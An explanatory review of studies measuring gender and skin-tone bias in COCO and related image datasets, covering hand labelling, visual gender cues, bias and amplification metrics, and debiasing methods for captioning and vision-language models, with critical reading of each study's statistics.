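By majority vote, the workers labelled 47.4 per cent of the people male and 23.7 per cent female, a ratio of two to one. They were unsure about 26.6 per cent and reached no consensus on 2.2 per cent. They contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces, and people who do not fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

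For whole images, the researchers used the label of the largest person, unless someone of the other gender was more than half as big. They labelled 47.4 per cent of images male and 21.0 per cent female, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Men therefore do outnumber women, though by less than the captions suggest.

The hand labels also show how much the captions miss. The 2017 caption rule had assigned a gender to 5,413 images. The hand labels agreed with 66.3 per cent of these and contradicted 1.4 per cent. The remaining 32.3 per cent had no reliable single gender, for instance because the person was too small or because men and women were both present. The workers assigned one gender to 10,780 images, of which the caption rule had labelled only 3,591 correctly. When both methods assigned a single gender to an image, they almost always agreed, but they often labelled different images. Longer word lists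 and stricter thresholds improved the caption labels but did not make them reliable.

This explains why Tang and colleagues found over 90 per cent of their labels correct, since they had already removed pictures of several people. It also casts doubt on some of Smith and colleagues' labels. They assigned a gender to 36 per cent of COCO's training images, but the hand annotators found a large enough person or group of one gender in only 27 per cent of the validation images. If the two sets are alike, at least a quarter of Smith and colleagues' labels are on images to which human annotators would not have assigned one gender.

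### How many people have darker skin

Dora Zhao and colleagues grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 61.0 per cent of the total and darker-skinned people 8.1 per cent, a ratio of 7.5 to one. For whole images the ratio was 9.2 to one.

The gender gap is wider among darker-skinned people. The ratio of male to female images is about two to one for lighter-skinned people and more than three to one for darker-skinned people. Only 226 of the 15,762 images (1.4 per cent) show darker-skinned women, too few to test reliably how a model treats them in any particular setting.

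The skin-colour labels are less certain than the gender labels. Two workers who judged the same person differed by almost 0.9 of a step on average. Types 5 and 6 make up only 3.6 of the darker group's 8.1 per cent, so more than half of that group are people near the dividing line or people whose exact type the workers disagreed about. Moving the line by one step would change the ratio considerably.

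The workers were 77.1 per cent white and 63.2 per cent male, and the researchers checked whether this affected the labels. Pairs of workers from different racial groups disagreed about skin colour no more than pairs from the same group (0.857 against 0.870 steps). The result for gender was similar. This makes it less likely that a different mix of workers would have produced different labels, but the comparison cannot detect an error that all groups share.

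### Whether captions differ by skin tone

Besides counting racial terms, Dora Zhao and colleagues asked whether the rest of the caption changes with skin tone. Darker- and lighter-skinned people appear in different scenes, so they matched images by scene before comparing captions. They covered the people with a flat colour, used a neural network to measure how similar the scenes were, and paired each image of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person. They kept the most similar 40 per cent of the pairs, 876 images in all.

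Sentiment-analysis software still rated the captions in the lighter-skinned half as more positive, with an average score of 0.073 against 0.059 for the other half, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference is statistically significant but tiny.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from a caption alone which group the person belonged to. They measured success by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole sentence, including any racial terms, scored 68.9. One that used only the 100 most common words, excluding racial terms, scored 61.8.

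Dora Zhao and colleagues conclude that writers describe similar scenes in different words depending on the skin tone of the person pictured. Among the most predictive words, "cat", "clock", "tennis" and "umbrella" were associated with darker skin, and "train" and "cake" with lighter skin. These words name things in the picture, so the difference in wording may only reflect different contents in the paired scenes.

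To show that the pairing worked, the researchers report that an image classifier could not tell the two halves apart when the people were covered (AUC 44.7 ± 9.3). But the same kind of classifier had reached only 55.4 on the full set before pairing. Because it barely detected the original differences, this test cannot show that pairing removed them.

### Older and newer captioning models

The researchers also trained six captioning models on COCO, five times each. FC, Att2in and DiscCap are older designs, while Transformer, AoANet and Oscar are newer ones based on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The table shows how much higher each model scored on images of lighter-skinned people than on images of darker-skinned people, as measured by CIDEr, which rates similarity to the human captions. It also shows how well a classifier could use common words in each model's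 captions for the paired images to tell the two groups apart.

| Model | CIDEr advantage for lighter skin | AUC from common words |
|---|---|---|
| FC (older) | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 65.9 ± 4.2 |
| Att2in (older) | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 1.5 |
| DiscCap (older) | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 63.0 ± 3.2 |
| Transformer (newer) | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| AoANet (newer) | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oscar (newer) | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 2.8 |

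Dora Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias is greater in newer systems and likely to grow. The table supports this only weakly. All three newer models did better on lighter-skinned people, but so did the older Att2in, by about as much. These gaps are also small compared with total CIDEr scores of 71 to 120, and they disappear on SPICE, which measures whether a caption names the right objects, attributes and relations. The word-based results for older and newer models largely overlap. The models also did not widen the difference in sentiment, because their captions are mostly neutral.

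The newer models differed most clearly from the older ones in their use of racial and cultural terms. The older models never used racial terms, and Transformer was the only newer model that did. It produced 2 captions with racial terms and 12 with cultural ones. For 10 of these 14 images, no human writer had used such a term. For example, it described a crowded farmers' market as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant. All three newer models sometimes produced offensive language. The newest of the six models dates from 2020, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

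Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, reused the hand labels to test whether captions leave some people out altogether, using images in which people fill more than a tenth of the picture. VinVL, a successor to Oscar, failed to mention darker-skinned people 1.1 ± 1.6 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, so the difference may be due to chance. In the human captions the difference was 0.03 ± 0.7 points. There is no sign that COCO's writers overlook darker-skinned people more often when the people are this prominent, though they may describe them differently.

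## Which parts of a picture give gender away

Counting finds differences only in things that someone has labelled, such as objects, skin tone or the size of a figure. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for other differences by removing part of each picture and training classifiers to predict whether its label was "male" or "female". If a classifier still does better than chance, the rest of the picture must contain a clue. They call such a clue a gender artifact, which they define as any visual cue correlated with gender labels that a classifier can learn and a person can interpret, such as a colour or a pose. The cue may come from how a dataset's makers collected pictures rather than from how the people in them look.

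### Predicting gender from altered pictures

Meister and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave a COCO image a gender label when two of its five captions contained words for that gender, and discarded the image if any caption contained a word for the other gender. For OpenImages, they used annotators' labels and left out pictures that showed both men and women. They trained a new classifier for each alteration and tested it on pictures altered in the same way.

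The scores are AUCs, not percentages of correct answers. An AUC is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random picture labelled female as more likely to be female than a random picture labelled male. Guessing gives 50.

| What the classifier had to work with | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Picture with the face covered | 92.0 | 79.8 |
| Person only, on black | 92.7 | – |
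| Background, with the person's exact shape blanked out | 79.6 | – |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| Person's silhouette only | 74.8 | – |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 | – |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0 | – |
| Rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Centre of that rectangle | 51.5 | – |
| Picture shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, in colour | 61.9 | – |
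| Picture shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, in grey | 51.9 | – |
| Picture shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, in colour | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Average red, green and blue | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| List of labelled objects | 75.4 | 63.3 |

Most of the information about gender comes from the person. When the person is clearly visible, including the background raises the score by less than one point, from 92.7 to 93.4. Covering the face makes little difference because hair, clothes and build can still be seen.

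The background scores can also reflect clues about the person. Blanking out a person's exact shape leaves an outline that may show long hair or a skirt. A rectangle hides the outline but still reveals the person's size and position, which alone score 58.0. The 70.8 for pictures with a rectangle over the person therefore doesn't measure the background alone.

Women filled 18 per cent of the picture on average and men 13 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues, using their REVISE tool, found that men filled about twice as much of the image as women in COCO. Both studies took gender from captions, so they may have measured different figures or selected different pictures. Size is related to the gender label, but it is unclear which gender appears larger in COCO.

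The classifier that used three average colour values got 58 of every 100 pairs right in COCO. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many men are on grassy sports fields, while many women appear in close-up and have lighter skin. Colour also matters in the shrunken pictures, since removing it at 28 × 28 pixels lowers the score almost to chance.

The objects in a picture reveal more about gender. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were the strongest signs of a male label, while hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were the strongest signs of a female one. Using only the 14 most gendered of COCO's 80 objects still gave a score of 72.1, compared with 58.0 for ten objects picked at random.

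The appendix to *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* rules out several simpler explanations. Covering parts of a picture in white instead of black made little difference, nor did using equal numbers of male and female images. A network whose earlier training contained no pictures of people still scored well above chance. COCO's cues also partly carry over to OpenImages, where a classifier trained on COCO pictures with the person covered by a rectangle scored 60.7, close to the 63.3 of one trained on OpenImages itself.

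If caption writers guess "man" because of a snowboard, a classifier trained on gender labels from captions is partly learning their guesses. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, instead used labels that Dora Zhao and colleagues had collected by hand for COCO. They left out pictures with several people and balanced the rest by gender. Detected objects alone gave the right gender for 76.3 per cent of these pictures, the background for 60.9 per cent, colour for 56.3 per cent and brightness for 51.0 per cent. So caption writers' guesses are probably not the main reason that objects predict gender.

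### Removing every cue

Some methods for reducing bias try to hide gender from a model, for instance by covering the person. Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible. They argue that the cues are everywhere and that a model needs some of them for its task.

The first reason is not enough by itself, because each experiment shows only that other cues remain after one kind is removed, not that every combination of removals would fail. Making the pictures small and grey comes close to removing all the gender cues, but it also removes most of the recognisable content, which is where the second reason applies.

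In COCO, the list of objects in a picture predicts the gender label with an AUC of 75.4, where 50 is chance. If a method transforms the pictures but a model can still identify every object, anyone can use the model's list of objects to make the same prediction. A method therefore cannot remove all the gender information from COCO as it stands without making some of the objects unidentifiable.

Partial removal might still be worthwhile if it brought the score from 93 down to 75, though a cue as weak as the person's position (51.5) may not be worth removing. The argument also depends on the mix of pictures, since objects would predict gender less well in a collection where men and women appeared with the same things.

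In a case study, Meister and colleagues examined a method in which one network learns to blank out parts of a picture so that another can no longer detect gender. Of the pixels it blanked out, 76.8 per cent were in the background, and these made up about a fifth of all background pixels. Meister and colleagues take this as a sign that the method mostly removes the scene rather than the person. But if people fill 13 to 18 per cent of these pictures, blanking out pixels at random would take 82 to 87 per cent from the background. The method therefore seems to have removed people somewhat more than random blanking would, unless the people in a picture together fill more than 23 per cent of it. Either way, losing that much background could make objects harder to recognise.

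Meister and colleagues recommend models that take differences between groups into account explicitly, and tests that report results for each group separately.

### Whether models use the cues

A high AUC shows that a classifier can be trained to predict gender from a cue, but not that a captioning model trained on the same pictures relies on that cue, or that the cue is a harmful stereotype. A green average colour is associated with male labels because of sports fields, and it is hard to see whom that harms, whereas the harm in a link between women and kitchens is easier to see. Meister and colleagues don't claim that the cues they found are harmful. They want dataset makers to decide, with the help of the people affected, which cues are acceptable for a given use.

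To find out whether a model uses the background to identify gender, one has to change the background while keeping the person the same. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) placed people from COCO in kitchens and on construction sites, with equal numbers of men and women in each. Without further training, CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, identified gender correctly in 71.4 per cent of pictures overall, but in only 48.3 per cent for the worst combination of gender and setting. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, had similar overall accuracy (71.3 per cent) but did better on its worst combination (64.2 per cent).

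The effect was far larger when the training data linked gender to setting. Zaazou and Thomas trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output, using pictures in which all the women were in kitchens and all the men were on construction sites. Its accuracy on the worst combination of gender and setting was 5.3 per cent, so it was relying almost entirely on the setting.

They also reduced this reliance without removing anything from the pictures. They pasted each cut-out figure onto many random backgrounds, averaged CLIP's numerical representations of the results, and trained the model to produce that average whatever the background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 5.3 to 74.7 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at recognising backgrounds. A model can therefore learn to ignore some of a dataset's gender cues, even if they cannot all be removed.

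Another experiment found less influence from the setting. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), an empty construction site produced almost no gender signal inside a model that processes images and text. The signal appeared when the researchers inserted a man or a woman, and was concentrated on that figure. An earlier test with a kitchen showed the same pattern. These results are compatible with Zaazou and Thomas's, because a kitchen could produce no gender signal when empty and still affect how a model classifies someone standing in it.

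### How context distorts bias scores

Researchers often measure a model's gender bias by searching COCO with captions stripped of gendered words and counting the men and women among the first *K* results. Smith and colleagues examined two such scores. For *M* male and *W* female images among the results, Bias@K is

(*M* − *W*) / (*M* + *W*), averaged over all searches.

MaxSkew@K compares the results with the collection. For each gender, it takes

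ln(share of the results / share of the whole collection)

and keeps the larger of the two values. If a collection is half female and 16 of the first 25 results show women, the score is ln(0.64 / 0.50), or about 0.25.

Smith and colleagues tested these scores on a search method that should have no gender bias. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones, then ranked captions by the words they shared with the query, giving rare words more weight. The method may not be perfectly neutral, since the list of gendered words leaves out "guy". On COCO's validation images, it had a MaxSkew@25 of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.15 for random results. Deleting male images until there were as many female images as male ones lowered the scores only to 0.25 and 0.24.

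The word-matching method scores badly because a search for a person on a skateboard correctly returns skateboarders, and in COCO these are nearly all male. Bias@K also has a simpler flaw, which is that it rates random results as more biased than CLIP's. About 70 per cent of the labelled validation images are male, so random results score 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while CLIP scores 0.23 for the first ten results.

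A classifier that read only the neutral captions still predicted the gender label with an AUC of 78.0. Smith and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on pictures with every person blacked out, and it reached an AUC of 63.4. ResNet-50 reached only 71.9 on whole pictures, far below the 93.4 that Meister and colleagues report for the same network, so these figures depend heavily on the labels and the training.

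### Pictures that differ only in the person

To separate the person from the context, Smith and colleagues built a contrast set, pairs of images that are alike except for one property. They started from 11,541 COCO training images that show one person and have a gender label. They cropped each image to the person and gave the crop to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman". They then pasted the edited crop back into the original scene. They made 16 edits of each image, eight for each gender.

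Many edits looked unnatural or failed to change the person's apparent gender. To filter these out, Smith and colleagues used CLIP to find the 50 real or edited crops most similar to each edited person. They accepted an edit only if at least five of the 50 were real and more than half showed the intended gender. They kept an original image only if it had an accepted edit of each gender, which left 3,973 pairs.

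CLIP identified the intended gender in 95.5 per cent of the filtered edits, compared with 93.6 per cent of the original photographs and 83.9 per cent of the unfiltered edits. This check is partly circular because CLIP had also chosen which edits to keep.

The table gives MaxSkew@25 for five models on the original versions of these images, on a subset with equal numbers of men and women, and on the edited pairs. CLIP-clip and DebiasCLIP are versions of CLIP modified to reduce bias. The OpenCLIP models are the same kind of model as CLIP, trained on public data.

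| Model | Original | Balanced | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million images | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion images | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

CLIP-clip appears clearly less biased than CLIP on the original images, but the difference shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 on the edited pairs. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depended on which scenes the men and women were in. This is good evidence that comparing models on ordinary COCO images can be misleading.

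Smith and colleagues go further and attribute the measured bias largely to background and other context, but their results do not support this. Editing lowered CLIP's score by only 0.04, to 0.23. A model unaffected by the person's gender would rank the two versions of each scene next to each other, so its first 25 results would contain about 13 of one gender and 12 of the other, for a score of 0.04. CLIP's 0.23 corresponds to about 16 and 9, so something about the edited people must affect the ranking. It could be their gender or side effects of the editing, since Smith and colleagues warn that a request for a more feminine person may produce pink clothes.

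The scores also depend on the filter. When the researchers filtered with DINO, another image model, instead of CLIP, only 571 pairs remained and all five models scored between 0.13 and 0.15. Switching filters changed CLIP's score twice as much as editing the photographs had.

### Blurring, masking and recolouring

Hirota and colleagues altered one feature of the pictures at a time: they shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10 to 30 per cent of the objects, or blurred the background. They avoided image generators because these have biases of their own. The changes were meant to leave each person's gender recognisable. When people were shown 200 of the most heavily altered pictures, their answers about gender matched the original labels at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

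They used COCO and three other collections with gender labels. For models that answer questions, they asked about personality, skills and suitable jobs, for instance whether the person is friendly or would make a good teacher. The bias score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. These are the COCO results for the mildest blurring and masking:

| Model | Original | Background blurred | 10% of objects masked |
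|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.69 | −3.88 | −3.22 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.13 | −3.01 | −1.48 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.80 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | −0.92 | −2.53 | −1.19 |
| EAGLE-8B | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Hirota and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the original score, which makes changes from small scores look large. The 166 per cent change for LLaVA-OneVision, for example, is a move from −1.13 to −3.01, less than two percentage points. They left out InternVL-2.5 on COCO because its score was almost zero.

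Small shifts still matter when researchers use the scores to rank models. On FACET, one of the other collections, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when objects were missing. Changes in brightness, which is nearly unrelated to gender in COCO, had little effect, so the scores do not shift with every change to an image.

All five CLIP-type models looked less biased on COCO when Hirota and colleagues masked objects, but more biased when they blurred the background. For one version of CLIP, MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results fell from 0.126 to 0.112 with the mildest masking and rose to 0.142 with the mildest blurring. If the background were just adding to the measured bias, blurring it should have lowered the score. Blurring may instead have raised the score by giving the sharp figure in the foreground more influence on the ranking. The experiment shows that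 bias scores depend on context, but not what the score would be without that context.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark of real photographs without such cues. They recommend reporting each bias score together with how much it changes when the pictures change, and suggest combining the two as

bias × (1 + *α* × relative change),

where *α* sets how much stability counts. They would trust a model with a bias of 0.05 and a 10 per cent change more than one with a bias of 0.03 and a 50 per cent change. The formula agrees only if *α* is greater than 2, and they do not say how to choose it, so reporting the two numbers separately is safer.

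Newer image editors allow tighter control because they can change only the face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, changing only the apparent race and gender of the face. Even with the same clothes and background, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to put the male versions in higher salary brackets. Gemini's answers varied less with gender than they did on an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs. Context may explain part of that difference, but the two sets also show different people.

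## What models trained on these datasets do with the bias

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues found that models amplify the bias in their training data, such as COCO's surplus of men, rather than just reproducing it.

### Bias amplification

The main example comes from imSitu, a dataset of about 125,000 photographs labelled with the activity shown, such as cooking, and the agent, the person doing it. In the training pictures of cooking, 67 per cent of the agents are women. After training, a model labelled the agent as a woman in 84 per cent of the cooking pictures it labelled, so the amplification for cooking is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17.

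For a whole dataset, they average over all objects or activities. Let *b*\*(*o*, *g*) be the bias score of object *o* for gender *g* in the training data. Let *b̃*(*o*, *g*) be the same score in the model's predictions, and |*O*| the number of objects. Then

amplification = (1 / |*O*|) × Σ [*b̃*(*o*, *g*) − *b*\*(*o*, *g*)],

where the sum runs over all pairs with *b*\*(*o*, *g*) above 0.5. Each object therefore counts once, for the gender it leans towards in the training data.

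Ordinary training can produce such a gap because, when a model cannot determine the agent's gender, guessing the more common one is more likely to be correct. A model that recognised gender in half of the cooking pictures and predicted "woman" for the rest would label the agent a woman in 0.5 × 67 + 50 = 83.5 per cent of them, almost exactly the observed figure.

On COCO the average amplification was 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, and about two thirds of the 66 objects became more skewed. Knives, forks and spoons moved further towards women, and keyboards and computer mice moved more than ten points further towards men. Objects with a training score above 0.7 had an average amplification of 0.081. (The results table gives 0.032 for one set of images and 0.040 for another, and 0.036 is the average of the two.)

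Jieyu Zhao and colleagues also corrected the model's predictions without retraining it, by adjusting them across all the test images together until each object's gender ratio was close to its ratio in the training data. This cut amplification on the COCO test images from 0.040 to 0.021 and barely changed accuracy. At best, the method leaves predictions as skewed as the training data. Hendricks and colleagues objected that it needs the whole test set at once and assumes that the test images have the same mix of people as the training images.

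### What the average misses

The formula treats 0.5 as neutral, so it does not account for there being more men than women in the dataset overall. Suppose men make up 70 per cent of the people in a dataset but only 60 per cent of those with umbrellas. A model that labelled only 55 per cent of the people with umbrellas as men would strengthen the link between umbrellas and women, but its score of −0.05 would suggest a reduction in bias. Increases for some objects can also cancel out decreases for others.

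The average also hides the direction of the error. If a model wrongly writes that a woman is holding a knife, it may have guessed "woman" because of a knife or "knife" because of a woman. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) devised a measure that separates the two. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, explain that it does so by holding one side fixed:

- From gender to object: among pictures of women, how much more often does the model name a knife than a knife is present?
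- From object to gender: among pictures with a knife, how much more often does the model name a woman than a woman is present?

Nair and colleagues applied the measure to BLIP, a captioning model, while hiding more and more of the people in COCO photographs. The amplification from object to gender rose from 0.41 to 1.08 points. This was expected, because the model has only the surroundings to use when the person is hidden. The score for skin tone rose overall, from −0.96 to 0.74, but Nair and colleagues count this as a failure of the measure, apparently because the score did not rise at every step.

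Measures that count labels or words still leave out most of a caption. To show this, Nair and colleagues selected COCO captions in which equal numbers of men and women appeared with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In the most skewed version, 45 of 50 men were lying on a bed and 5 were sitting, and the numbers were reversed for women. The directional measure stayed at 0.50, meaning no bias. Two measures that use the whole caption gave 0.72 and 0.89.

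### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

The lower of those two scores comes from LIC, short for "leakage for image captioning". Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, designed it to test how well a classifier can guess a person's gender when the caption doesn't state it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Mask every gendered word in the human captions and in the model's captions.
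2. Replace each word in the human captions that the model never uses with a placeholder. People use a richer vocabulary than models, and without this step it would give the human captions extra clues.
3. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions, using equal numbers of images of men and women.
4. For each set of captions, add up the classifier's confidence in its correct guesses and divide by the number of captions.
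5. Subtract the human result from the model's result.

Suppose there are four model captions and four human captions. The classifier correctly predicts gender from three of the model's captions, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so their score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.60. It correctly predicts gender from two of the human captions, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, so their score is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. LIC is the difference, 0.25. A positive LIC means that the model's captions reveal gender more than the human captions do.

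This doesn't have to involve a stereotype. If some people mention a trick and others a ramp or a board, but a model always writes "skateboard", its captions may be easier to classify even if they are all accurate.

Hirota and colleagues tested older captioning models and newer transformer-based ones, using the gender and skin-tone labels that Dora Zhao's team had collected for COCO. Their most surprising result was that Equalizer, a model other researchers had built to reduce gender bias, amplified it as measured by LIC.

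### Equalizer

Hendricks and colleagues built Equalizer in 2018 to stop captioning models from guessing a person's gender from the surroundings. They tested it on two sets of COCO images labelled "man" or "woman" from their captions. COCO-Bias keeps COCO's imbalance of about three men to one woman, and the balanced set has 500 images of men and 500 of women. A caption counted as an error if it named the wrong gender, but not if it used a neutral word such as "person".

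The baseline was a standard captioning model with further training on COCO-Bias. It made errors on 12.83 per cent of the COCO-Bias images and 19.30 per cent of the balanced ones. Equalizer adds two penalties to the usual training:

- The appearance confusion loss applies to pictures in which the person's outline has been filled with a flat colour. The penalty is |*P*(woman) − *P*(man)|, so the model does best by treating the two words as equally likely.
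- The confident loss applies to whole pictures. For a picture of a woman, the penalty is *P*(man) / *P*(woman). If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. Only the ratio matters, so this penalty does not discourage the word "person".

The table compares Equalizer with the baseline and two simpler remedies. The last two columns are for COCO-Bias. All figures are percentages.

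| Model | Errors, COCO-Bias | Errors, balanced set | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.83 | 19.30 | 46 / 34 / 20 | 75 / 4 / 21 |
| Equal numbers of men and women in training | 12.85 | 18.30 | 48 / 34 / 19 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
| Extra weight on gendered words | 13.56 | 16.30 | 61 / 30 / 10 | 88 / 7 / 5 |
| Equalizer | 7.02 | 8.10 | 57 / 13 / 30 | 59 / 5 / 36 |

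The baseline got the gender wrong for a third of the women but only 4 per cent of the men. Equalizer cut the error rate for women to 13 per cent. It also named their gender correctly more often, so the drop in errors did not come only from writing "person" instead. For men, Equalizer did not make fewer errors, and it used neutral words much more often.

Equalizer did not entirely stop guessing people's gender. When the researchers hid the people in the test pictures, it still mentioned men twice as often as women. For pictures of people with motorcycles, male words made up 40 per cent of the mentions of a person in the human captions, 81 per cent in the baseline's and 65 per cent in Equalizer's.

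### Whether Equalizer made the rest of the caption worse

Equalizer's penalties apply only to the words "man" and "woman", so the rest of the caption could become more stereotyped without raising the error rate. LIC was meant to detect this, but Nair and colleagues found two weaknesses in it.

LIC depends on the sentence encoder, the network that converts captions into numbers for the classifier. Nair and colleagues tried six encoders, and the standard deviation of Equalizer's LIC score across them was more than five times its mean, so the choice of encoder could determine whether Equalizer appears to amplify or reduce bias.

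The placeholders can also erase bias from the human captions. If a model never uses the words "tire" and "diaper", LIC replaces both with the same placeholder, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become identical. The human captions then look less biased than they are, and the model appears to amplify bias more than it does. When Nair and colleagues substituted the closest word in the model's vocabulary instead, the average score for human captions rose from 0.669 to about 0.70.

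Nair and colleagues propose their own measure, DBAC, which uses the whole caption and scores bias from object to gender separately from bias from gender to object. Scores run from −100 to 100, and negative scores mean less bias than in the human captions. From object to gender, Equalizer scored 25.5, slightly better than the 27.4 of the model it builds on. From gender to object, Equalizer scored −8.9 and the original model −43.7. Nair and colleagues conclude that Equalizer reduced the first bias and worsened the second, although by their measure its captions were still less biased than human ones from gender to object.

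DBAC's gender-to-object score is also flawed, because it multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how often the captions name the object. A model that named objects half as often as people do would score −33 even if the classifier did equally well on both sets of captions. All 13 models that Nair and colleagues tested scored below zero in this direction, which may only mean that they name fewer objects than people do.

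The evidence that Equalizer made fewer gender errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the rest of the caption more biased.

### Five kinds of harm

None of these scores distinguishes a harmless difference from an insulting one. Wang, Barocas and colleagues started from the harms that captions can do to the people in the pictures. They used a list of five, which other researchers had drawn up for image tagging:

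- Denying people the chance to identify themselves, by assigning them to a category without their consent.
- Reifying social groups, by presenting the link between a group and certain visible features as natural.
- Stereotyping, by repeating oversimplified beliefs about a group.
- Erasing, by failing to recognise people or things associated with a group.
- Demeaning, by describing a group as lower in status or less deserving of respect.

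They measured these harms in captions that VinVL, a leading model at the time, wrote for 17,360 COCO images. To look for stereotyping, they searched for words that the picture did not support, and found at least one in 65 per cent of the captions. About two thirds of these cases involved things missing from the picture's labels. The rest were descriptions that were too specific or claims that no picture can confirm, such as someone's occupation.

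Wang and colleagues call the 65 per cent an upper bound. Their method flagged "street" as too specific when the label was "road", and it counted real objects as invented if the annotators had not labelled them. The figure is therefore useful for deciding where to look for stereotypes, but it does not measure how common they are.

They also tested whether VinVL mentioned an object less often for some people than for others when the object was equally visible. It mentioned ties less often when the main person was a woman. Of the 500 most common types of object, 23 showed a difference by gender and 20 by skin tone. These totals are only weak evidence of a general pattern, because 500 ordinary tests at the 95 per cent level would produce about 25 differences by chance. The exact chance rate is unclear, since they may have tested fewer than 500 types and they used repeated random splits of the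 same pictures.

VinVL's captions were in some respects less demeaning than the human ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that 58 human captions contained a demeaning word and that none of VinVL's did. Human writers called a woman "a female" in 33 captions, a usage that never appeared in VinVL's. They suggest this is because models' captions are less varied than people's.

They also searched for four specific insults, such as calling a Black man a boy or a woman a girl, and found 178 cases in the human captions and 27 in VinVL's. The difference is mostly because each picture has five human captions and only one from VinVL. The rates are about 2.1 and 1.6 per thousand captions. The gap in demeaning words is real, since VinVL would have produced about 12 at the human rate.

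### Larger models

Most newer captioning systems are large vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can follow instructions. They name the wrong gender far less often than the models of 2018. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six of these models on 2,130 COCO images, half of men and half of women. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.69 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the 2018 baseline.

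Part of this improvement comes from differences between the tests. Both studies counted neutral words as correct, but Xiang and colleagues used hand-labelled pictures of one person each, in which annotators could identify the person's gender. The 2018 labels came from captions and included people who were hard to see. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 30 points to less than two.

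The newer models still guess a person's gender when it is unclear. COCO has 3,410 images in which annotators were unsure of the main person's gender. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on half of these images while developing BioPro, a method for removing such guesses. LLaVA-1.5 used a gendered word in 36 per cent of its captions and LLaVA-NeXT in 16 per cent.

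BioPro changes a model's internal representation of a picture without retraining the model. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in the person's gender and little else, and subtracted one representation from the other in each pair. They then found the two directions, *U*, that account for most of these differences. BioPro removes the part of a representation *h* that lies along them:

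*h*′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)*h*

It does this only when that part is small, because a person whose gender is clear usually produces a larger one.

The table shows the percentage of captions with a gendered word. Ideally, this percentage would fall for unclear images and stay the same for clear ones. LIBRA is an earlier method that reduces gender bias by correcting finished captions.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
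|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Instruction not to guess | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

(Lin and colleagues tried two instructions, and the table shows the one that removed more gendered words.)

A plain instruction removed more of the gender guesses than BioPro did, but it also removed far more gendered words from captions of people whose gender was clear. LIBRA made the guessing much worse. A method can therefore score well on one kind of gender bias and badly on another.

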